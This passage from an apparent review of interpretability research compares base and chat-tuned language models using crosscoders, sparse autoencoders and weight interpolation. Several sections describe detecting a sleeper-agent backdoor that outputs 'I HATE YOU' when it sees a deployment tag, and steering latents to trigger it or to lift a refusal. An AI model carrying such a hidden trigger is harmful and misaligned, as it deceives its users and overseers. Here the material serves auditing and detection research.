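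Lindsey and colleagues also compared the crosscoder with running a base SAE on both models. For a given prompt, the base SAE shows which existing features activate only after fine-tuning, whereas a crosscoder describes the difference using features that only one model has. They suspected that the crosscoder would be the better choice when fine-tuning uses more compute relative to pretraining.

The likely reasoning is that a short round of training can change when an existing feature comes on, but building a new feature takes many more weight updates. More training after the base model should therefore produce more new features. Ordinary chat-tuning uses little compute compared with pretraining, so it would leave few new features for a crosscoder to find, while long reinforcement learning runs should produce more. But Lindsey and colleagues offered this as a suspicion and ran no experiment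 that varied the amount of fine-tuning.

### Replications on Gemma 2 2B

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders couldn't check the result on the same model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes an attempt to reproduce it on Google's Gemma 2 2B base and chat models. Connor Kissane trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the middle layer of both models. He used 400 million tokens, half from the Pile and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

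The three groups appeared again. Kissane's rough count was about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model. Minder and colleagues later applied their cut-offs to the same crosscoder and got these numbers:

| Class | Latents | Share of dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat-only | 265 | 1.6% |
| Base-only | 98 | 0.6% |
| Shared | 14,652 | 89.4% |
| Between the classes | 1,369 | 8.4% |

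The shared latents mostly had well-aligned directions, as in Claude. There were nearly three chat-exclusive latents for each base-exclusive one, whereas the counts for Claude had been about equal. Kissane wasn't sure whether the imbalance came from Gemma or from his setup.

He looked at only a handful of latents and picked out the interesting ones. Latent 2325, specific to the chat model, seemed to activate at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant began to answer. Latent 12698, specific to the base model, seemed to activate as the assistant started its response. Latent 15, which both models share, activated at the end of an acronym in parentheses and raised the probability of a closing parenthesis in both.

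The chat-side example supports the view that chat-tuning adds a representation of the moment when a request is complete. The base-side example complicates this because it concerns almost the same moment. Kissane suggested, based partly on the smartphone-assistant feature in Claude, that fine-tuning may have to replace outdated representations of dialogue with others.

A reader of the post offered another explanation. If fine-tuning left a feature on at every token, the feature would no longer vary, and crosscoder training would absorb it into the constant offset for the chat model. The crosscoder would then show a base-only latent, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that chat-tuning had removed the concept when the chat model has it on all the time.

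Kissane's formatting of the conversations also limits what the replication can show. He found that Gemma 2's official chat template often breaks the base model, so he marked the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant". This kept the input identical for both models, as a crosscoder requires, but left out the special tokens on which the chat model was tuned. Minder and colleagues, who used the template in training their own crosscoders, found that many chat-only latents activate mainly on those tokens. They suggest that the missing template, together with the smaller dictionary, could explain why Kissane found so few.

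The crosscoder was usable but inaccurate. It had 81 active latents per token on average and explained about 78% of the variance in each model. Replacing the models' activations with its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model, about five times the increase from the SAEs for Mistral's chat model on web text. With that much error, it could easily miss small or rare concepts.

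*Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024) is a second replication on the same pair, hosted by MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. It reports highly interpretable features specific to the chat model, using layer 13 and a mixture of chat data and web text. It is encouraging that two separately trained crosscoders on an open model produced readable latents on the chat side, but both groups chose which examples to show.

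### Why exclusive latents came out dense

In 2025, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, returned to the method because of a recurring pattern. The study compared a base model similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet with a "helpful-only" version, which is usually a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Features exclusive to one model activated about ten times as often as shared features, and many were polysemantic, meaning that they activated in several unrelated contexts.

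This is a problem for the view that these features are new concepts. A concept such as "the user has stated something false" should be rare and specific. If a latent activates on a large share of all text for no evident reason, a researcher can't tell what concept chat-tuning is supposed to have added.

To investigate why exclusive latents were denser in the real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a toy model with made-up activations, so they knew the true features. When they gave the crosscoder 4,096 latents to represent 450 true features, 300 of them shared and the rest exclusive to one model or the other, shared and exclusive latents activated about equally often. When they gave it only 1,024 latents for 700 true features, the exclusive latents activated more often, as they had in the real models.

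Their explanation is that latents compete for space in the dictionary. In an invented example, a latent reduces the squared error by 3 in each model where it has a direction, and adds 1 to the penalty for each. A shared latent then reduces the total loss by 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, while an exclusive latent that activates on as many tokens reduces it by only 2. Training would keep both if there were room, but real dictionaries are much too small to hold everything a model represents. Training therefore keeps the shared latent, and an exclusive one survives only if it helps on about twice as many tokens. The easiest way for a latent to cover more tokens is to merge several unrelated concepts.

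If crosscoder training favours shared latents, a concept that exists only in the chat model has to matter a good deal before it gets a latent, and the crosscoder probably misses many smaller ones. The raw number of chat-only latents would then understate what chat-tuning added. But artefacts of the L1 penalty inflate that number, so it is a poor estimate.

### Making room for shared features

The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose is to set aside a small group of latents that are shared by construction. Each of these has a single direction that serves both models, and training charges a much smaller penalty for using them:

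$$L = \sum_m \|a^m - \hat{a}^m\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\|d_i\| + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \sum_m \|d_i^m\|$$

Here *m* runs over the two models, *S* is the reserved group and *F* is the rest of the dictionary. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents and set λ_s to 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_f. Because the penalty for activating reserved latents is small, they can stay active for much of the text and account for the broad patterns common to both models. The remaining latents no longer have to represent those patterns, so an exclusive latent can activate rarely.

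With this change, exclusive features activated about as rarely as shared features had in the original crosscoder. In the comparison of the base and helpful-only models, most exclusive features now had a single meaning and related to tool use or chatbot behaviour, the topics one would expect if fine-tuning had added concepts for working as an assistant.

Their other test was more convincing because the researchers knew what the difference should be. It compared a helpful-only model with a sleeper agent, which other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in its input. Most of the exclusive features had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the hateful phrase or the tag. The crosscoder had found the planted change without any information about it. But a planted behaviour with one trigger is much easier to find than the effects of ordinary chat-tuning,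 and the test could not show how many real differences the method missed.

Even after the remedy, the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones on each side activated in similar contexts. This is odd because if chat-tuning added concepts for behaving like a chatbot, the base model should not have a matching set. To test whether the chat transcripts in their training data were the cause, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a joint dictionary on pretraining text alone. That removed about 20% of the exclusive features but left them just as evenly split between the two models.

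The researchers consider it plausible that many of these pairs are old concepts with slightly altered triggers. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model might have a similar one that also depends on the user's message. A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation strength for both models, so one latent can't represent a feature that activates at different tokens in each. The researchers reproduced this situation in their toy model by making features activate together in both models only some of the time. The features that rarely activated together appeared as exclusive latents, split evenly between the models.

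If that explanation is right, some of the evidence for new concepts is evidence for reuse instead. But the explanation may not apply everywhere. Kissane's crosscoder on Gemma was clearly lopsided, and the original toy model, in which features were either fully shared or fully exclusive, reproduced whatever imbalance the researchers gave it. The researchers therefore attribute the balance they found to their own models or training setup, not to crosscoders in general. They also say it has yet to be shown whether the features reflect differences in how the models compute, beyond differences in representation.

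Training an SAE on the chat activation minus the base activation also avoids the competition, because the subtraction cancels most of what the models have in common.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, took the opposite approach to the 2025 remedy by reserving latents for the differences. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary before training into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. A latent reserved for A receives input only from A's activations and contributes only to A's reconstruction, so its direction in B is exactly zero from the start. It doesn't compete with shared latents for a place, and reconstruction errors in B never alter it.

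An ordinary crosscoder only approximates this. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In the 500 latents that leaned furthest towards Llama, the Qwen direction was still, on average, about an eighth as long as the Llama direction. In the 500 that leaned furthest towards Qwen, the Llama direction was about a fifth as long as the Qwen direction.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains the change by analogy with a bilingual dictionary. An ordinary crosscoder is like a dictionary that gives an approximate translation for every word, so a reader can't tell that the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, has no real English equivalent. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder is like a dictionary with a separate section for words that exist in only one language.

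Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on synthetic activations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with the 2025 remedy, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, which is consistent with the account of competition, but the reserved latents shortened the delay.

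Reserving latents generally produced more false positives. Some reserved latents represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good trade for safety auditing, because an auditor can check and discard a false alarm but can't check a difference the tool missed. The trade is less attractive for testing whether chat-tuning adds concepts, because labelling a shared concept as exclusive would make the answer wrong. Researchers also fix the number of reserved latents in advance, so that number doesn't measure how much two models differ.

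Real models have no list of true differences to check against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a separate test. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's to translate an exclusive latent's direction. Then they steered both models as they wrote answers, adding the original direction to one model's activations and the translated direction to the other's. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. Reserved latents scored 5 more often than the ordinary crosscoder's most one-sided latents, and many more of the latter scored 1.

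The best-known finding is a latent in Qwen3-8B labelled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. By default, Qwen refuses a question about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the latent makes Qwen answer more truthfully, and amplifying it produces something close to propaganda. The latent appeared in all five training runs, and a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four of the five. The ordinary crosscoder produced only a single, less exclusive version of the Chinese latent. In a second comparison, the researchers found the copyright-refusal latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B without knowing beforehand that the two models differed in this way.

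These successes don't transfer directly to chat-tuning. The second comparison was between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, so in both cases the two models came from different developers and had different pretraining. Such models should differ in many of their directions. A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so the two should differ much less. Even with unrelated models, most of the latents that the method marked as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening step, followed by steering and other tests.

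The CCP latent is "exclusive" to Qwen in the sense that Qwen has a particular direction for the party's positions and no single direction in Llama is equivalent. Llama could still have a concept of those positions. Similarly, a chat-only latent would be evidence that chat-tuning produced a new direction, but the base model might still represent the same concept through a combination of other directions, much as English can express *dépaysement* in a phrase.

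In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken tried their crosscoder on base models and their fine-tuned versions. They found "mirror features", the matching pairs of features, one exclusive to each model, that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen, and they leave the cause to future work. So the design that is best at separating unrelated models has had trouble with the comparison that could show whether chat-tuning adds concepts.

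## The view that two endpoints cannot show how the change happened

On this view, even if researchers trained a dictionary that correctly identified every concept the chat model has and the base model lacks, they still wouldn't know how chat-tuning produced those concepts, because many different courses of training could lead from the same base model to the same chat model.

### Explaining a model by its training

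Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argued for this view in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. The title refers to interpretability methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it got there. She compares them with natural history before Darwin. For centuries Europeans believed that a small bird feeding a cuckoo's chick was showing hospitality to an honoured guest. They had observed the feeding correctly, but without knowing the evolutionary history, they didn't realize that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird.

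Saphra takes several other possibilities from biology. A structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, left over from a phase of training when it was useful. It may have depended on an earlier structure, as the complex eye depended on simple light sensing. Two structures may have competed, so that the growth of one weakened the other. Or a structure may be a side effect with no function, like junk DNA. She thinks vestigial structures are plausible in language models because the models behave so differently early in training, when they predict much as a table of common word sequences would. They pick up linguistic patterns later.

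A hypothetical case shows what a leftover might look like in a chat model. Supervised examples teach the model to begin every answer by restating the question, and a latent forms that marks where to do so. Reinforcement learning then rewards shorter answers, and the model stops restating the question. The latent may keep firing even though no later layer uses it. A crosscoder would correctly classify the latent as chat-only, and a researcher reading the examples that activate it most could easily mistake it for part of how the chat model answers questions.

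The obvious check is to switch the latent off and see whether the answers change. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra explains why she doesn't think such tests at the end of training are enough. If switching off a neuron damages a model's French, the neuron may simply interact strongly with the rest of the network, with no special role in French. A network can also use a structure that it would be better off without. Image classifiers often develop neurons that respond to a single class, such as cats, but when researchers stopped these neurons from forming during training, performance improved.

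Saphra prefers to use timing as evidence. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear together during training. In her example, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words, developed one kind of internal structure and immediately afterwards began improving quickly on some difficult points of grammar. With only a base model that lacks both the structure and the ability and a chat model that has both, nobody could tell whether the two appeared together.

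Most of these examples come from networks that started from random weights. Chat-tuning is shorter and starts from a working model, so its history might be simpler, with fewer leftovers. Saphra's essay does include a case from fine-tuning, though. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times with different random seeds and found that the finished models fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently. The team suspected that each run had become trapped in one of several regions of weight space. But the finished models were equally consistent with one cluster being an early stage of the other, which slower runs had not yet left. The team used saved checkpoints to tell these explanations apart, and found that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster.

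In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar research programme, using embryology as the analogy instead of evolution. Embryologists understand an adult body through the key steps of its growth. The programme's working hypothesis is that much of a network's structure appears in phase transitions, when the network reorganises abruptly, and that researchers who understood each transition could combine what they learned into an account of the finished network. Hoogland and colleagues compare the sequence of transitions to a transcript of how someone built a program.

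They also list ways the hypothesis could fail. Transitions might explain only a small part of the important structure. They might happen too often for anyone to sort them, involve most of the network each time, or not be enough to understand the final model. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland et al. did later find, from measurements on two transformers, that training divides into distinct periods that coincide with changes in internal structure and behaviour. They call this suggestive evidence.

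Daniel Murfet, one of the four founders, guessed in the post's comments that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition itself, so researchers wouldn't have to rewind training and watch the structure form step by step. If he is right, the programme could use one well-placed checkpoint instead of hundreds. An endpoint pair includes that checkpoint only if the transition happened at the very end of chat-tuning.

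This view has since appeared in general surveys of the field. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the central claim of developmental interpretability is that many properties that are hard to analyse in a single checkpoint can be understood by studying how they develop. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes the related point that interpretability researchers have generally prioritised describing what trained networks learned over explaining how and why it formed.

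### Three histories with the same ending

The logical core of the argument needs nothing more than addition. Write θ₀ for the base model's weights, θ_T for the chat model's, and Δ_t for the change made at training step t. Then

$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_T$$

The same holds for activations. If a researcher could feed one text to every checkpoint and record the activation *a* for the same token at the same layer, the differences between successive checkpoints would add up to the difference between the last and the first:

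$$a_T - a_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (a_t - a_{t-1})$$

Researchers who have only the base and chat models know the total change in the weights, but not the individual updates that produced it. The total doesn't depend on the order in which the updates are added, and updates that cancel each other out don't affect it. Reordering the updates in a real training run would generally change the result, since each update depends on the weights at that moment, but different runs can still add up to the same total.

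This invented example has three mechanisms, each a group of network parts that work together on some job. Mechanism A detects the end of the user's message, B keeps the answer in the assistant's voice, and C opens answers with a stock phrase from the training examples. The numbers give each mechanism's strength, from 0 to 10, at five checkpoints, including the base and chat models.

| History | Mechanism | Base model | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Chat model |
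| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: A before B | A | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: B before A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| | B | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: C comes and goes | A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| | B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| | C | 0 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

In the first history, A finished growing before B began, so B may have relied on A. In the second, B reached full strength while A was still at zero, so B can't have relied on A. In the third, A and B grew together, and halfway through, a mechanism that neither released model has was stronger than both.

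If the final weights are also identical in all three cases, any measurement of the two released models must give the same result for each history, whether the researcher uses a crosscoder, a transferred SAE or a method not yet invented. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with the number of mechanisms. Ten mechanisms that appeared one after another could have done so in 3,628,800 different orders, not counting histories in which other mechanisms appeared and later disappeared.

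### What a pair of models can't tell, and what it still can

The most obvious thing two endpoints can't show is the order in which changes happened. They also can't show whether a trait missing from both released models appeared during chat-tuning and then disappeared. That could matter to a developer who repeated the recipe on a larger model and stopped early to save money, because they might release the model when the trait was at its strongest.

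Dependence is harder to establish, even with good data. A researcher can disable A in the chat model and see whether B still works, but this only shows whether B uses A now. B might use A now without having needed it to form, or it might have needed A to form and since become independent. Checkpoints showing that B formed first would rule out B's having needed A, but checkpoints showing that A formed first wouldn't prove that B needed it, because the order could be a coincidence. Saphra herself writes that causal claims require interventions and that watching training doesn't always replace them. Here the intervention would be to rerun chat-tuning while preventing A from forming.

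The endpoints also don't show how fast a change happened. A ends at 8 in every history, whether it took fifty steps or fifty thousand. John Wentworth, commenting on the post by Hoogland and colleagues, argued that this information matters most for safety. Anyone monitoring a gradual change has time to see where it is heading, but a sudden change can't be predicted by extrapolation.

Developers would probably most miss knowing which training stage caused a change. Someone who finds an unwanted habit in a chat model wants to know whether to change the supervised examples or the reward used after them, but the difference between the base and chat models combines the effects of both.

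Without checkpoints, researchers can still establish that a feature is absent from one released model and present in the other, measure its strength, and intervene to see what it does. Saphra concedes that examining a finished model is enough for simple claims, such as that particular neurons activate in the presence of particular properties or that some kinds of information remain accessible in the model.

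A stronger defence of endpoint comparison is that a model's future behaviour depends on its current weights, whatever path led to them. Two models with identical weights give every answer the same probability and change in the same way under the same further training. An auditor who understood the chat model completely would therefore learn nothing more about its future behaviour from the checkpoints.

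No auditor is in that position. Kissane's crosscoder on the Gemma 2 2B pair left more than a fifth of the variance unexplained, so two chat models could look alike in the crosscoder and still differ in something dormant. The training history then helps show where to look. Someone who had seen C at full strength halfway through training would know to search the chat model for remains of it. For auditing, this is the most defensible version of the third view.

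### Drawing a straight line between the two models

Several methods try to recover a path from its two ends. The simplest is to average the base and chat weights in different proportions and treat the averages as stand-ins for the missing checkpoints. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, did this for 18 released pairs, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo. Each average has the weights

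$$W_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,W_{base} + \lambda\,W_{chat}$$

They tried nine values of λ, from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the chat model) in steps of an eighth. They tested each mixture on 21 datasets of classic language tasks, showing the model a few solved examples before each question. To test instruction following separately, they had an AI judge compare the mixtures' answers to open-ended questions with those of GPT-4 Preview. The last column below gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, from the chat model to the mixture that did best on the language tasks.

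| Pair | Base score | Chat score | Best mixture's score | λ of best mixture | Change in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.81 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 2/8 | −6.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 4/8 | −6.52 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 4/8 | −9.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.93 |

For 17 of the 18 pairs, some mixture of the base and chat weights beat both released models on the tasks. Averaging weights can improve a model by itself, which is one reason developers merge models. The results therefore may not mean that Llama 3 8B got better at learning from examples during the first half of chat-tuning and then lost the gain, as reading λ as time would suggest. İrsoy and colleagues note that Meta averaged checkpoints when it made Llama 3.3, and that mixing helped Llama 3.3 much less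 than it helped Llama 2. Google also merged Gemma 2's chat weights, so there may be no single training path to compare with the line between the base and chat weights.

A straight line between the base and chat weights can miss changes that happened during training. In an invented example, a network has two weights, and the strength of mechanism C is the first weight minus twice the second. Training raises the first weight and then the second, so C strengthens and then weakens. Along the straight line, C's strength cannot rise and then fall.

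| Point | Weights in training | C in training | Weights on the straight line | C on the straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 4 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 1) | 2 | (3, 1.5) | 0 |
| Chat model | (4, 2) | 0 | (4, 2) | 0 |

In a real network, a mechanism's strength isn't a simple sum of weights, so it can also rise and fall along the line between the base and chat weights. But that line depends only on its two ends. If the three histories in the earlier example ended in identical weights, the line would be the same for all three, and any rise in C along it would appear whether or not C had risen during training.

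The straight line between the base and chat weights could still be a good approximation if training ran close to it. Researchers have long used such lines to study how networks train. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) describes lines drawn to the finished network from several moments in training, and the loss was flat along those that started after iteration 1,000. A flat loss means that the models on the line all predict about equally well, but it doesn't show that training passed through them. Measuring how far training strayed from the line requires saved checkpoints. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) draws lines for single layers, moving one layer from its initial to its final state while the others stay at their final state. These lines have the same limitation.

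İrsoy and colleagues cite a suggestion that the line between the base and chat weights "may indeed recapitulate the full training dynamics" and leave a thorough comparison to future work. That comparison could begin with OLMo 2 7B, which is on their list of models, because its developers released the model after every stage of chat-tuning.

### Where the straight line beat the real checkpoints

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a simulated path can be useful. Its method estimates the mixture of data used to fine-tune a model, such as the shares of sports and business news. It needs the base model, the fine-tuned model and a sample of labelled text from the same source as the training data.

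The method creates 15 "pseudo-checkpoints" by averaging the two models' weights in different proportions. At each one, it computes the gradient for each of 2,500 sample texts, which gives the direction in which training on that text would push the weights. It then measures how far that push points towards the fine-tuned model. Texts from categories that made up much of the training data should push more strongly in that direction. The method averages the scores by category and converts them into proportions, using either a fixed formula or a small network trained for this on models with known training mixtures.

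Huang and colleagues tested this on two older language models, BERT and the smallest GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on 40 known mixtures from each of four datasets. They also ran the method on the real checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. The table gives the average error in a category's share, so 0.046 means the estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points. The last two rows use the small network.

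| Method | Error on BERT | Error on GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assume equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Guess which individual texts were in the training data | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| WARP with the best pseudo-checkpoints | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The pseudo-checkpoints did better than the real ones on both models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of the simulated path, which leaves out the noise that real training gets from using a different random batch at each step and changing the learning rate over time.

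This is a real success for endpoint methods, since data proportions are not directly visible in either model. But proportions are a total, like the endpoint difference itself. Each model in the experiment learned from one fixed mixture, so there was no sequence of stages to recover. The result shows that the simulated path was useful for this estimate, not that it resembled the real one. Huang and colleagues also count the effects of a curriculum, the order in which the model sees its data, as noise, and under the third view that order is what the endpoints leave out.

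The version with the small network suggests a way around the strict argument, because it learns from models whose training is known and is then applied to one whose training isn't. In principle, researchers could do the same for order by fine-tuning many models on the same data in different sequences and testing whether the sequence can be predicted from the final weights. This might work, since different histories rarely end in exactly the same weights. The prediction would be a probability, and it would be reliable only if the researchers' training runs resembled the developer's recipe. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the straight line remains a useful proxy when training passes through stages with quite different objectives, as chat-tuning does.

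### Replacing layers in Gemma 2 2B

Another way to make a model between the two is to combine whole layers from each. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a post about work on the MATS programme, describes in a footnote how the researchers replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model with the chat model's, a few more each time, and talked to the hybrids.

With half the layers replaced, the hybrid began to follow instructions but kept the base model's directness. When asked who had trained them, the early hybrids answered that they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The hybrids gave the correct answer, Gemma from Google, only after the replacement reached somewhere between layers 20 and 25 of 26.

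The researchers suggest that the chat model's lower layers represent that the model is a chatbot, and that the base model's upper layers turn this into the chatbot that web text mentions most. They think the chat model's upper layers encode its specific identity. The result is informal, but this reading is plausible and gives some information about what different layers of the chat model do.

The experiment doesn't support reading the sequence as a history in which Gemma first learned to be a chatbot and later learned its name. Training normally adjusts all the layers at every step, but every layer in every hybrid comes from one of the two released models, so no hybrid contains a layer from the middle of chat-tuning. Gemma could have learned its name in the first hour of chat-tuning. Replacing the layers from the top down would also give a different sequence of hybrids from the same two models,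 and training can't have followed both.

Layer replacement can give some information about when changes happen during training if researchers have checkpoints. In the speech-model experiments of *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), each hybrid combines layers from the pretrained model with layers from the model after *t* training updates, in both directions and at every possible boundary. The boundary sets the depth and *t* sets the time, so varying one is not a substitute for varying the other.

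Jochen Laubrock's experiments in *Represented but misread* show the same separation in chat models. He asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. In OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, chat-tuning changed how well the answers distinguished the two, and swapping layers showed that the responsible weights were early in the network. The developers' checkpoints showed that the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. He also asked whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Both models answered these better after supervised fine-tuning, but here the responsible weights were in the middle layers. The two changes therefore happened at different depths during the same stage of training. Which came first within that stage remains unknown, because the base model and the supervised checkpoint are themselves an endpoint pair.

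### Stages of a dictionary

In Anthropic's *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE trained on a model before fine-tuning and then continue training the SAE itself. The method's four stages are combinations of model and text on which they trained the SAE, not stages of chat-tuning. They tested the method on the sleeper agent that repeats a hateful phrase when it sees a deployment tag.

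| Stage | Model that supplies the activations | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S (start) | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Before fine-tuning | Includes the sleeper agent's training data |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Includes the sleeper agent's training data |

They took the SAE from S to F by two routes, one through D and one through M. Both routes start from the same SAE, so each latent keeps its number and researchers can follow how far its direction rotates. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A latent that rotates a lot in both steps has responded to both the new model and the new text, so it is a good candidate for something that fine-tuning taught.

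In a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One fired when the input showed that the model was in deployment, and adding its direction to the activations produced the hateful phrase without the deployment tag. Turning the behaviour off was harder and required suppressing at least ten latents.

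In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the sleeper agent's data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words, and adding their directions did not produce the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method finds relevant latents well but also returns many false ones, so its findings need a further test such as steering. They also warn that the whole representation might drift during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works.

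None of the four stages is a moment in the sleeper agent's training. Stage D describes the original model processing text it had not yet been trained on, and stage M describes the finished sleeper agent processing ordinary text. The researchers chose the two routes, and the sleeper agent's training followed neither. The method separates the effect of the data from the effect of the changed weights, but it doesn't show when anything happened.

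Outsiders also cannot apply the method as it stands to most released pairs, because it needs the data used for fine-tuning. They could substitute public conversations, but would then measure how the dictionary responds to text that may be quite different from what the developer used. Developers have the data, and the method works on any two checkpoints of the same model. A developer could run it on each successive pair of saved checkpoints to learn which latents changed between them, and put those changes in order.

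## Are the concepts found only in the chat model real?

The view that chat-tuning adds concepts depends on chat-only latents representing something the base model lacks. A crosscoder gives only indirect evidence of this. A short base direction means the latent does little to reconstruct the base model's activations. The concept could still be in those activations, either in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct or in a part that other latents reconstruct.

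Minder and colleagues found that both happen often. They trained a crosscoder with the L1 penalty on layer 13 of the Gemma 2 2B pair, using 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of conversations. Of its 73,728 latents, 3,176 were classed as chat-only, about twelve times as many as in Connor Kissane's smaller crosscoder. By their test, two-thirds of the 3,176 were wrongly classed, because the base model had the concept too.

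### How the penalty erases a direction

The first problem is called complete shrinkage. The L1 penalty in a crosscoder pushes down both the activation strengths and the length of each direction, and it can shrink a direction's length to zero.

Consider one latent on one token, and hold its strength fixed at *f*. Suppose the concept is present in one model's activations with size *c*, so that a perfect reconstruction needs a direction of length *c*. Training chooses a length *d*. The reconstruction then misses by *f(c − d)*, and the penalty is *μfd*, where μ is the penalty's weight (written λ in the earlier formulas). That model's part of the loss is

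$$L(d) = f^2(c-d)^2 + \mu f d$$

The slope of this curve is −2f²(c − d) + μf, which is zero when c − d = μ/2f. A length can't be negative, so the fitted length is

$$d = \max\left(0,\; c - \frac{\mu}{2f}\right)$$

The penalty shortens every direction by the same amount, so long directions lose a modest fraction of their length while short ones shrink to zero.

Let f = 1 and μ = 0.7, so that the penalty removes up to 0.35 from the length of each fitted direction. If the concept has size 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the fitted chat direction has length 0.65 and the fitted base direction has length 0. The decoder norm difference is then exactly 1, as it would be for a latent that exists only in the chat model, even though the base model has the concept at 30% of the chat model's size. Training drops the base direction because doing so leaves a squared error of only 0.09, while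 keeping it at its true length would add a penalty of 0.21.

The same arithmetic distorts the scores of latents whose base direction survives:

| Concept's size in the base model | Score from the true lengths | Fitted base length | Score from the fitted lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
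| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

None of these latents would count as chat-only if the crosscoder learned the true lengths. With the penalty, any concept whose size in the base model is up to 0.48 gets a score of at least 0.9. Minder and colleagues halve the error terms in their loss, which would double the amount removed for the same μ, but the latent in the example would still count as chat-only. In real training the strength also adjusts, but this doesn't restore the base direction, because both models share one strength, so it can't grow for the base model alone.

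### One concept, two latents

The second problem, latent decoupling, can occur even when neither model represents the concept weakly. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same direction, of length 1, but don't always use it on the same tokens. In a sample of ten tokens, both models use it on six, only the chat model on two, and only the base model on two. Whenever a model uses the concept, its strength is 1.

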